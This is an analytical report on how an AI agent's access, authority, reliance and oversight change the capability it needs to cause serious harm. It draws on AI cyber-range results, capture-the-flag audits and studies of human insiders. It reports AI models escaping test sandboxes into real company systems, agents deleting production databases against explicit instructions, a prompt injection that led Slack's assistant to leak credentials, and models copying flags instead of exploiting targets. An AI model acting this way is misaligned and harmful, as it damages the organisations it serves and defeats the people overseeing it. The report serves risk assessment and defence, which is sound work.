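# How an AI system's access changes the capability it needs to cause serious harm

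## Outside attackers, insiders and AI agents: what is being compared

An AI model can have the same abilities in two places but very different access. On a public website, the model returns text, and a stranger who wants to use that text to damage a company still has to find a way into the company's systems. Inside the company, the same model may run as an agent, which means that software turns its output into actions. If the company gives the agent production credentials, the keys and passwords to the live systems that serve its customers, one bad command can delete a database. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of security problems in AI agents, reports that outside users typically have no direct right to reach a back-end database or delete files on a server, while organisations often grant agents those rights.

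This matters to anyone who has to set or judge the level at which an AI model counts as dangerous. Developers of advanced models and some governments use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on general-purpose AI, describes the usual form as an if-then commitment. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use a biological weapon, the developer adds security measures, limits on use and real-time monitoring. Such a rule depends on what the model can do, regardless of where it is used. A usage threshold also depends on how and where people use the system. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the heading "Capability or usage threshold" for its list, and its entry for misaligned systems in high-stakes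 settings considers reliance and access as well as ability.

A model reaches a threshold based on outside attacks only when it can break in, gain control and do the damage. A model that already has the credentials may only need the ability to do the damage. The size of the gap between these two levels of ability is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on which cases are compared.

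### Outsiders, insiders and privileged access

An external attacker is a person or AI system that starts with no authorised access to the target. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that supply the most advanced models in the EU, describes non-state external attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major attack infrastructure of their own and no existing access to the target. The chapter's entry for insider threats covers hostile operations by humans, AI models or AI systems that have access to sensitive resources, as well as accidental leaks of a model. It does not specify a budget, headcount or skill level.

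Other definitions differ on whether an insider must be human. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The US standards institute NIST uses the broader word "entity", defining an insider as an entity inside the security perimeter that uses its authorised access in ways that those who granted it did not approve. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for the British defence think tank RUSI, starts by defining an insider as a person who betrays trust and argues that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

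Security practitioners have not settled whether AI agents count as insiders. CISA revised its guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026 and added material on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity-management company SailPoint, went further than the guide explicitly does, saying in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that insiders now include AI agents, alongside contractors and vendors.

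In this report, an insider is a person or AI system that has, or had, authorised access to the systems it harms. This definition is narrower than CISA's in that knowledge alone is not enough, and wider in that it includes AI systems. One fair objection is that insider threats suggest betrayal, which implies a motive, and an agent that misreads an instruction has betrayed nobody. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) also separates the two cases, attributing insider risk from agents to their autonomy and traditional insider risk to human motivation and limited attention. The definition leaves out motive because the comparison here is of abilities. Access saves an insider work, and an agent with valid credentials has that access whatever produces its behaviour.

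Many insiders can do very little. A support agent that reads customer tickets is an insider, but it cannot change the ticketing system. Privileged access means rights beyond those of an ordinary user, such as an administrator's power to change or delete whole systems. NIST defines a *privileged user* as someone trusted to perform security functions that ordinary users may not. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Privileged user accounts* lists the powers to change system configurations, other accounts' privileges, security settings and the event logs that investigators read after an incident. It also includes accounts with limited rights that can still bypass some of a system's controls, so job titles and account names are poor guides to whether access is privileged. An insider without privileged access may still have to gain greater rights, which is called privilege escalation, before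 it can do much harm.

### The four parts of a deployment position

"Insider" is too coarse a label for setting a threshold. A better unit is an AI system's deployment position, meaning where it sits relative to what it could damage. This position has four parts: the system's access, its authority to act, how much people rely on it, and how closely anyone checks it.

Published frameworks divide the subject slightly differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses criticality, access and permissions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses deployment context, affordances (the resources and opportunities a system has to affect the world) and permissions. The European Commission separates risk sources into a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and a third group that includes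 tools, human oversight and the number of users.

Access means the systems, data, credentials and tools that an actor can use. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s example, an AI system with access to cloud computing can create new computing resources, while a customer service chatbot cannot. A system's access includes everything it can actually reach, which may be more than anyone meant to grant. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described Claude models that reached the internet during security tests because an outside evaluator's test environment had a configuration error. A review based on the intended design would have recorded no internet access.

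Authority to act is a separate matter. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can open a social media site and read posts but has no permission to publish any. Conversely, a system may have permission to publish but no way to reach the site. Cases are harder when only an instruction limits the system's authority. Stix and colleagues also mention a coding system that wiped a production database after its users had explicitly told it to change nothing. The users had not authorized the change, but the system's technical permissions allowed it. Only an enforced limit is an obstacle, so an assessor who finds "the agent is not allowed to do this" should ask what would happen if it tried.

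Reliance is the easiest part to overlook because it needs no technical rights. A system that recommends drug doses in a hospital pharmacy may have no power to change any record, but if pharmacists follow its advice without checking it, a wrong dose still reaches the patient. Stix and colleagues make a related comparison within a military organisation. An AI system that transcribes archived documents there carries a different risk from one in active use for choosing targets.

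Checking covers anything that can stop an action before it takes effect or reveal it soon afterwards. For example, a coding agent's changes may wait for a human reviewer or go live within seconds. According to CISA (2026), organisations are increasingly building agents into mission-critical environments. In May 2026, CISA and partner agencies from four other countries recommended that organisations introduce agents incrementally, with rigorous monitoring and human oversight, according to the NSA's summary of their guidance. Checking also tends to weaken as a system's authority grows. A system with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without its overseer's knowledge, as Stix and colleagues point out, so human oversight is then only nominal.

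The four parts do not add up to a single score. Wide access with no authority to change anything, under close watch, may be safer than narrow access to one critical switch that nobody monitors. This is the case for least privilege, the rule that an actor gets only the access its task requires. An assessor also cannot measure ability first and consider position later. Stix and colleagues note that a system's tools partly determine how close it comes to its full capabilities, so a test with few tools can understate what the same model will do with more.

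### Three sizes of harm

Position is relative to a particular harm, and writers on AI risk use "serious" and "catastrophic" for events that differ by many orders of magnitude. An agent with one company's credentials may be a single step from disrupting that company's work, but this doesn't necessarily put it a single step from causing a national emergency.

The smallest of the three sizes is loss to one organisation. *Owner-Harm* (2026) lists eight categories of damage that agents do to the people who deploy them. They include leaks of credentials, exposure of private data, and the hijacking of an agent so that it serves an attacker under its owner's identity. Such losses can be severe for the victim but are usually minor by national standards. Stix and colleagues, for example, classify the deleted production database as a "Deviation", their term for events that cause some harm but are relatively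 easy to contain.

A larger harm is the disruption of services that many people depend on. US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The EU code treats serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as its own category, which companies must report within two days, compared with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. For a monetary threshold, Stix and colleagues cite a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security. It set the threshold for a national-level event at $100 million in direct losses for floods, earthquakes or cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and at $1 billion (about $1.4 billion after inflation) for a cyberattack on data.

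Definitions of catastrophe differ. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and says that it is not adopting any statutory definition. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the largest models, sets a far lower threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

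So one very large company's losses could, in principle, meet California's test of catastrophe while falling far short of Anthropic's. The research literature leans towards the higher end. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control over AI. Twelve were concrete enough to estimate their cost, and the lowest estimate was about $30 billion. If a threshold mentions catastrophe without defining it, readers have to guess where in that range it falls, and how much access counts as "close" depends on their guess.

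### Deliberate, directed and accidental harm

An AI system might delete a database for any of three reasons. It may be acting against its developers' and users' intentions in pursuit of some other goal, a person may be using it to do the damage, or it may have made a mistake.

Deliberate harm by an AI system falls under misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. "Deliberate" need not imply anything about inner experience; the report defines the relevant capabilities purely by observable outputs and their effects. To cause this kind of harm, a system needs both the ability and a tendency to use it. Sabotage is deliberate damage to an organisation's systems, data or decisions by someone or something with access to them. It falls under misalignment when an AI system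 is the source.

When a person directs the harm, that person supplies the intention and the AI system may supply little more than its access. The person may be an employee. They may also be a stranger who never logs in, which blurs the line between outsider and insider. *From Thinker to Society* describes attackers who use agents to perform operations that access rules would otherwise deny them. *Owner-Harm* cites a case from August 2024 in which an attacker without insider access planted text that caused Slack's AI assistant, which had that access, to reveal credentials from a private channel.

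Causing harm by accident takes the least capability. One pattern in *Owner-Harm* is a coding agent with broad file access that deletes production directories after an ambiguous instruction to clean up. Stix and colleagues call such failures "pure malfunctions" when misalignment plays no part, and expect them to occur occasionally even if the alignment problem is solved. Capability thresholds are poorly suited to preventing these accidents because a more capable model may make fewer such mistakes. The danger could therefore be greatest below the threshold, among models that are capable enough to be deployed but still unreliable.

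Booth told SecureWorld that when someone or something acts under legitimate credentials, it is very difficult to tell whether the cause was malice, a simple mistake or a compromised account. Incident records have the same ambiguity, and many of the incidents involved no sabotage, so the records are an imperfect guide to how much ability an AI saboteur needs.

### Why position changes the odds

An example with invented numbers shows how much position could matter. Suppose an attack from outside has five stages, some to gain entry, some to gain greater control and the last to do damage, and an AI system succeeds at each stage it reaches half the time. It would complete the whole attack about 3% of the time. An AI system already inside, with the access and authority that the earlier stages are meant to gain, faces only the damage stage, so it would succeed half the time.

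| Starting position | Calculation | Chance of causing the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Inside, one stage at 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Outside, five stages at 50% each | 0.5⁵ | about 3% |
| Outside, five stages at 87% each | 0.87⁵ | about 50% |
| Outside, five stages at 50% each, ten tries | 1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰ | about 27% |

If p₁ to p₅ are the chances of success at the five stages, the outsider's chance is the product of all five and the insider's is p₅ alone, so the insider's advantage is 1/(p₁p₂p₃p₄). With every stage at 50%, the advantage is a factor of 16. The third row matters most for thresholds. Someone who considers only outside attack, and calls a model dangerous once it has an even chance of success, will not call it dangerous until it reaches 87% at every stage. The insider already has an even chance at 50%. Repeated attempts close part of the gap, but with every stage at 50%, the outsider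 needs 22 complete tries to pass an even chance.

The calculation assumes that the stages are independent, so that success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. This isn't true of real targets, because an organisation that is careless about one thing is often careless about others. Suppose half of all targets are weak, with a 90% chance of success at each stage, and half are strong, with a 10% chance. The average at each stage is still 50%, but the chance of getting through all five stages at a randomly chosen target is about 30%, compared with about 3% if the stages were independent. Defenders also rely on independence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes defence in depth as layers of independent safeguards, so that others hold when one fails. Layers that share a weakness give less protection than the same number of independent ones.

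The 27% also depends on the attacker being able to try as often as it likes, and on each try being independent of the others. Tries against the mixed targets are not independent. The chance of success reaches about 50% after ten tries and then stays there, because almost all the remaining targets are strong ones, against which repetition barely helps. In other circumstances, the table understates the attacker's chance. In the table, the attacker starts again from the beginning after every failure, but a real attacker may be able to repeat only the stage that failed. Two tries at each stage raise the chance per stage to 75% and the chance for the whole chain to about 24%, nearly as high as with ten complete attempts.

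The table also assumes that attackers are never detected. If each failed try carries a 20% risk that defenders detect the outsider and shut it out for good, its chance of success over ten tries is about 13% instead of 27%, and even unlimited tries raise it only to 14%. Detection works on insiders too, and a check before the action takes effect can undo most of their advantage. If a reviewer must approve the damaging step and wrongly approves one such request in ten, the insider's chance of success falls from 50% to 5%, close to the outsider's 3% on a single try. That holds only if the reviewer's judgement is independent of the agent. A reviewer who relies on the agent's summary of what the change does may catch much less.

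All of these figures apply only once a person or an AI system tries to cause harm. They don't measure how often that happens, and a public model with millions of users may be used by far more people who want to do harm than an internal agent ever will be. Accidents involve no attempt, so their risk is measured over ordinary tasks instead. An agent that makes a destructive mistake once in 10,000 tasks has about a 63% chance of making at least one in its next 10,000.

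The factor of 16 comes from assuming that all five stages are equally hard. If the chance of success is instead 90% at each of the four earlier stages and 10% at the last, where the damage is done, the outsider succeeds about 6.6% of the time and the insider 10%. Access still lets the insider skip four stages, but it raises the chance of success by a factor of only about 1.5, because the hardest stage is one that both attackers must complete.

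## Estimating what an attacker outside an organisation must be able to do

The example above simplified an intrusion into five equal stages with invented odds. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a study in which the US consultancy tested AI models as attackers, divides an intrusion into seven stages. The outsider surveys the target, gains a first entry, makes that entry stable, obtains credentials, escalates its privileges, moves to other machines and reaches its objective. The objective is typically control of the domain, the central directory of accounts and computers on which a company's network depends. Any damage the attacker intends comes after these stages. An AI agent whose owner has already made it a domain administrator has this control from the start, so it doesn't need to go through the seven stages.

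Getting through these stages takes more than knowledge of computers. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers on AI agents that do security work, and describes that work as a cycle of inspecting the evidence, forming a hypothesis, running a tool, interpreting the output and revising the plan. An agent needs good hypotheses to find a way in, and it needs memory to keep going over many steps, because it has to know what it has already scanned and which ideas have failed. An outsider will also make many wrong guesses, so it has to notice and abandon them before they use up its time or get it detected.

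Nearly all the evidence on outside attacks concerns a single victim, so in this section serious harm means loss to one organisation, the smallest of the three sizes of harm.

### How outsiders get in, and what AI has added

How good the hypotheses must be depends on the target. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study that pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in which an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. Among the 19,905 breaches left after excluding errors and insiders' misuse of their access, attackers got in by exploiting software vulnerabilities in 31% of cases and by abusing credentials in 13%. Credential abuse had been the most common route the year before.

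An attacker can use a known vulnerability that the victim has not fixed, and recognising one takes much less ability than finding a flaw that nobody knows about. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of those flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days.

These figures can't be used to calculate the odds of success, though, because Verizon counts breaches and there is no matching count of failed attempts. The victims are also likely to be easier targets than the organisations that kept attackers out, so an estimate based on these breaches will understate the capability an outsider needs to breach a well-run company.

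Verizon also examined attackers' use of generative AI and found that the median actor researched or used AI help for 15 documented techniques, while some did so for 40 or 50. Most of the AI-assisted malware performed functions that existing malware already performed, with 55 known examples in the median case. Under 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none.

This suggests that AI was adding speed and breadth more than new methods. It may still have given some attackers new abilities, because an established technique can be new to the person using it. Verizon's figures don't distinguish experienced attackers who saved time from beginners who did something for the first time, and a threshold based on how much a model helps novices depends on that distinction.

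The data are also old for this subject. They cover incidents from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, according to Verizon, and no AI model completed a full simulated attack on a company network in British government tests until 2026. On 22 September 2026, Alexander Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches. By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

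The NCSC's explanation is close to Verizon's. None of the weaknesses under attack was new, and the AI agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker would lack. But the agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from their failures and cost little to run at scale. Persistence and recovery from error are two of the abilities an outsider needs, so this is a gain in ability even if every method is old. For now the agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, but the agency warns that future tools may be quieter.

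### Simulated attacks on company networks

Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises, come closer to measuring the odds that an attack succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a 32-step range called The Last Ones that runs from reconnaissance to full takeover of a small company network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 to 9.8 over that period. Raising the budget tenfold increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular skill to raise it.

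Models then began to complete the range. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that in later testing the model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10.

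Completing all 32 steps in three attempts out of ten requires high reliability on each step, about 96% if the steps are independent and equally hard. Completing them in six out of ten would require about 98%. A gain of two percentage points per step would therefore double the success rate for the whole attack, which helps explain why scores on long exercises can jump suddenly. The steps weren't equally hard, however. The average attempt completed 22 steps, so the seven failed attempts must have completed about 18 each, whereas equally hard steps would predict about 12.

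AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, is a much better defended network, representing a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and the NCSC. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted way through, so there is no set list of steps to count. The models start on a machine with network access but no credentials for the company's domains, and must gain administrative control of the research domain. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

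| Exercise | Reported | Set steps | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | 32 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | 32 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Industrial control system | May 2026 | 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | No planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | No planted route | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
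| Zero Energy | December 2026 | No planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened cyber range took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission's ten-person attacker with up to €1 million now seems to have more money and people than needed, at least for a network like this one.

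The models also worked as Nie and colleagues describe. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems and repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. That is still very high, but all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they give little evidence of how often the model would succeed across a hundred companies whose security varies.

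The starting position was also easier than AISI intended. Zorz reports that an error in the configuration of the range's router let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The Last Ones has a similar gap, because it tests what happens once an attacker is on the network. Neither exercise fully measures entry from the open internet, which is the first difference between an outsider and an insider. AISI also switched off a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. However, it thinks that better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human guide could all improve the models' results.

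### Defenders, tools and cheaper models

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no person or AI system responding to alarms, which is probably its largest difference from a well-run company. The median run took 15 hours, so defenders would have that long to notice something, whereas an insider with the right credentials may need only one command.

There is little evidence on attacks against live defence. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attacking agents' success fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. The company develops such tools, so it has an interest in the result, and the range is too wide to show how much defence helps. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, thinks autonomous AI defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on, according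 to Martin's November article.

Developers' own documents add evidence on the hardest part of the outsider's work, finding flaws that nobody knows about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the September release, rates the model at the company's highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI says the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step, if it has "the right tools and access". The rating therefore describes the model together with its tools and access. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, supports the claim about flaws. The model found and exploited several unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in widely used software and mobile systems, and its successful runs were substantially cheaper. Anthropic wrote in its September system card that Claude Fable 5.1 and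 Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. The tests it names include two based on real software, the Firefox browser and a collection of open-source projects.

A model's rating can also change when someone improves the software around it. According to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026), only Claude Mythos finished when Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network, but a cheap harness, the program that feeds a model its tasks and runs its tools, then closed the gap. Booz Allen concludes that evaluators should measure the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. It is a defence contractor arguing for more spending on AI offence and defence, so its framing deserves some caution, but this finding agrees with AISI's view that better supporting software could raise scores.

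The safeguards on the best models are a weaker barrier than they appear, because an attacker can choose a different model. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run without its developer's controls, performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. Those tasks are much shorter than a network attack, and open-weight models may lag further behind on long tasks. Still, people who set capability thresholds should probably assume that safeguards will keep an ability from outsiders only for months.

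### Intrusions run largely by AI

Real intrusions test the step that the ranges leave out. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that Booz Allen calls the first large-scale one conducted almost entirely by AI. By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country. According to Martin's November article, an October incident at the European Commission reportedly involved one of the AI attack frameworks that the NCSC has since warned about.

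How much people contributed to such attacks is harder to establish. Booz Allen says, in general terms, that AI now executes much of an intrusion and humans intervene "only at critical decision points". Counting actions would understate what people contributed. If they chose the target, judged which stolen access was worth pursuing and decided when to stop, they supplied abilities that the model may not have had and that an AI system working alone would need.

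The clearest case of an outside attack without human direction came from a test. According to SecurityBrief US, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and then accessed production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were outsiders there because they had no authorised access, and nobody steered them towards that target. However, they were undergoing a security evaluation that asked them to attack something, so the case is strong evidence of ability but weaker evidence about what a model would do during ordinary work.

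Other developers then found similar events. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means such as exposed credentials, according to Martin's September article. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped its attack after concluding that the system was real, according to SecurityBrief US. Unlike the Hugging Face intrusion, which needed a newly discovered flaw, most of the others needed only a weakness that the target had left exposed, much like the breaches in Verizon's data.

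### What a solved challenge shows

Much of the other evidence on AI hacking comes from capture-the-flag challenges, small exercises in which the solver proves success by submitting a secret string, the flag. They take few resources to run and are easy to score. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute builds ranges because these challenges have little realism, have limited complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly.

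Another problem with scoring is that a correct flag doesn't show how the model got it. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran six models on 240 challenges from four widely used benchmarks and reconstructed each of the 1,435 attempts from its log. For every flag, they checked whether the model had actually exploited the target before the flag appeared.

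The models recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of them, the model had carried out an attack that supported the answer. For another 10.9%, it had worked out the answer by reasoning that human reviewers could verify. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. In one of those cases, the model couldn't reach the target, so it found the organisers' published solution online and copied the flag. In another, the model wrote that the challenge was well known and produced the flag from memory.

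Only 17 of the unsupported flags came from memory or lookup, while in 151 cases the challenge had left the flag where the model could read it. When Milner and colleagues counted only executed attacks, every model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%, and the ranking of the models changed. The size of the drop depended far more on the benchmark than on the model. Cybench had the lowest success rate of the four benchmarks, yet 31% of the flags recovered on it were unsupported, compared with 8.6% on the benchmark with the smallest share.

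Two AI models did most of the judging, and one of them was also being tested. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 attempts without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was genuine and 86.7% of those that no exploit had been demonstrated. Errors at that rate could change the headline shares by a few percentage points but wouldn't eliminate the problem.

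A correct flag is decent evidence that a model can solve that challenge, but weaker evidence that it has the skill the challenge was meant to test. For someone setting a threshold, a discount of about a fifth is a reasonable starting point for these four benchmarks, but it shouldn't be applied to others without checking. There is also a case for a smaller discount, because real attackers read exposed secrets too, and several of the summer's incidents began that way. A model that spots an unguarded flag has therefore shown an ability that would be useful to an outside attacker, though it hasn't shown that it could get into a more carefully protected network.

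Tests can also underestimate what an attacker could do. Milner and colleagues capped spending at $3 per attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost more than fifty times that. A low cap can hide an ability that a patient attacker could use. Nie and colleagues add that studies of security agents often follow protocols too different to compare, which makes it risky to infer a trend from different teams' published scores.

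The same questions apply to the ranges. Zero Energy is stronger evidence than most flags because a model can't have memorised the way through a new private network with no planted route. Like an exposed flag, the router error gave the models an easier way past one part of the exercise, and a count of completed runs doesn't show that.

### How much of the outsider's requirement AI models now meet

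Since the spring of 2026, models given access to a small, weakly defended network have been able to do the rest of what an attacker must do. On a hardened but unmonitored network, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have done nearly all of it with their safeguards off. Entry from the open internet has been measured less well, but the Hugging Face intrusion shows that models can break into at least one real company this way. None of the results here shows that a model can defeat an alert security team. The cyber ranges also end once the model has control of the network, so they don't test whether it could use that control to cause severe damage.

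The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how this changes the insider's advantage. If GPT-6.2 Astra gains control of a network like Zero Energy at least 78% of the time, starting with that control would multiply its chance of doing damage by at most about 1.3. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is only a few months apart from Astra, failed every run on the same network, so being given control could raise its chance from almost zero to a good one. Deployment position therefore matters most for models that are too weak to break in by themselves, and a threshold based on outside attack would classify those models as safe.

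## Estimating what an insider needs, from human cases

Human insiders are the best-documented attackers who start with access. Their cases show how much skill an attacker needs to do damage when an employer has already supplied the credentials. The largest collection comes from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, which together published four reports under the title *Insider Threat Study* between 2004 and 2008. In this section, serious harm again means loss to one organisation.

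The *Insider Threat Study* report on government agencies (Kowalski, Conway and colleagues, 2008) lists 149 US cases between 1996 and 2002 in the whole collection. The researchers found them in news and court databases and in Secret Service files. They defined insiders as current or former employees or contractors who had deliberately exceeded or misused their authorised access.

For each case, the researchers worked backwards from the damage to when the insider first had the idea. They then answered several hundred questions about the person and the methods, using investigators' reports, court records, news articles and interviews. The sources often lacked an answer, so many of the percentages below are based on fewer cases than the headline totals.

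### Fraud by bank employees

*Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) examined 23 incidents in banking and finance, involving 26 insiders. The insiders used simple, legitimate commands in 87% of the incidents. Only 9% involved scripts or programs, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had scanned a system for weaknesses beforehand. Only 23% of the insiders held technical jobs. Half of the 20 insiders for whom the researchers had the information did not know what technical security measures their employer used.

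Fifteen of the 23 incidents involved fraud, and one of them shows why so little skill was enough. Two credit union employees whose job was to update customers' credit reports took money for several months to remove bad entries and invent good ones. The fraud cost more than $215,000. The employees had no technical barrier to overcome, because they made false entries with the same command they used for honest ones.

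These insiders did need some knowledge of the business. In 70% of the incidents, they exploited or tried to exploit gaps in applications, rules or procedures, such as a check that a supervisor could override. A clerk learns about such gaps by doing the job, but a stranger who broke into the same account would have to discover them.

Some fraud involves technical skill. In the costliest case, a currency trader hid losses of more than $600 million from his bank over about five years. He had written much of the software that the bank used to record and audit trades, and his supervisor also managed the auditors responsible for checking him. He had technical skill and authority, and the checks on him were weak. It's hard to say how far he would have got with only one of these three advantages.

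### Sabotage by technical staff

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) covers 49 incidents in which the insider mainly wanted to sabotage the organisation or harm a particular person. In 61% of them, the insider used only relatively unsophisticated methods, such as ordinary user commands or weaknesses in physical security. In the other 39%, the insider used at least one method that was more sophisticated, such as a script, toolkit or network scan.

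These insiders were very different from the bank employees. Most of them (86%) held technical jobs, most often as system administrators or programmers. Their employers gave 57% of them administrator access when they were hired, and another 33% some other privileged access.

By the time they attacked, only 43% still had authorised access to the system or network. Another 26% had left, but their employer had failed to disable their old access. About seven in ten could therefore still use access that their employer had granted. The employer had disabled access for the remaining 31%, who had to find another way back in. One former employee exploited a security weakness that he had reported to his managers while he worked there and that they had never fixed.

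This makes it harder to use the 61% figure to estimate how much live access helps an insider. Keeney and colleagues do not break down the insiders' methods by whether their access still worked. An insider who has to get back in may need a more sophisticated method than one who can log on, so the share of simple methods could be higher among insiders with working credentials.

"Unsophisticated" also describes the method, not the insider's skill. In 86% of the 28 cases where Keeney and colleagues had information about programming ability, the insider could write code or scripts. A skilled administrator may use a simple command because it is enough. The method is therefore a better guide than the job title to the technical ability the damage required, but an imperfect one, because the administrator may have known from experience which command would do the most damage.

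### Why fraud and sabotage required different skills

The two other reports in the series help explain the contrast. Kowalski, Conway and colleagues covered 36 incidents in government, and *Insider Threat Study* (Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore, 2008) covered 52 in information technology and telecommunications.

| Report | Incidents | Share involving sabotage | Insiders in technical jobs | Simple methods | Authorised access at the time |
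|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking and finance | 23 | 17% | 23% | 87% | 78% |
| Government | 36 | 33% | 26% | 80% | 85% |
| IT and telecommunications | 52 | 58% | 63% | 42% | 50% |
| Sabotage in all sectors | 49 | All, or harm to a person | 86% | 61% | 43% |

Samples with a larger share of sabotage cases also have a larger share of technical staff, partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. Keeney and colleagues left out incidents where the main motive was money or theft, and fraud made up most of the banking sample. The two reports describe nearly opposite kinds of insider, so their results don't contradict each other.

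The reports define the column on simple methods differently. The IT report counts taking over another account as a relatively sophisticated method, while the sabotage report leaves it off its list. Insiders in the sabotage report took over or created accounts in 60% of cases, so using the IT report's definition would probably lower the sabotage report's 61%, perhaps by a lot. The gap between 61% and 42% is therefore little evidence about whether IT companies attract more skilled insiders.

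The banking report has a small comparison that avoids some of these problems. Randazzo and colleagues write that the only four insiders in technical jobs committed the four acts of sabotage in their sample. Their figures don't quite fit this, since they also report that 23% of the 26 insiders held technical jobs, which is six people. They add that managers found 33% of the technical insiders difficult, which is possible with six people but not with four.

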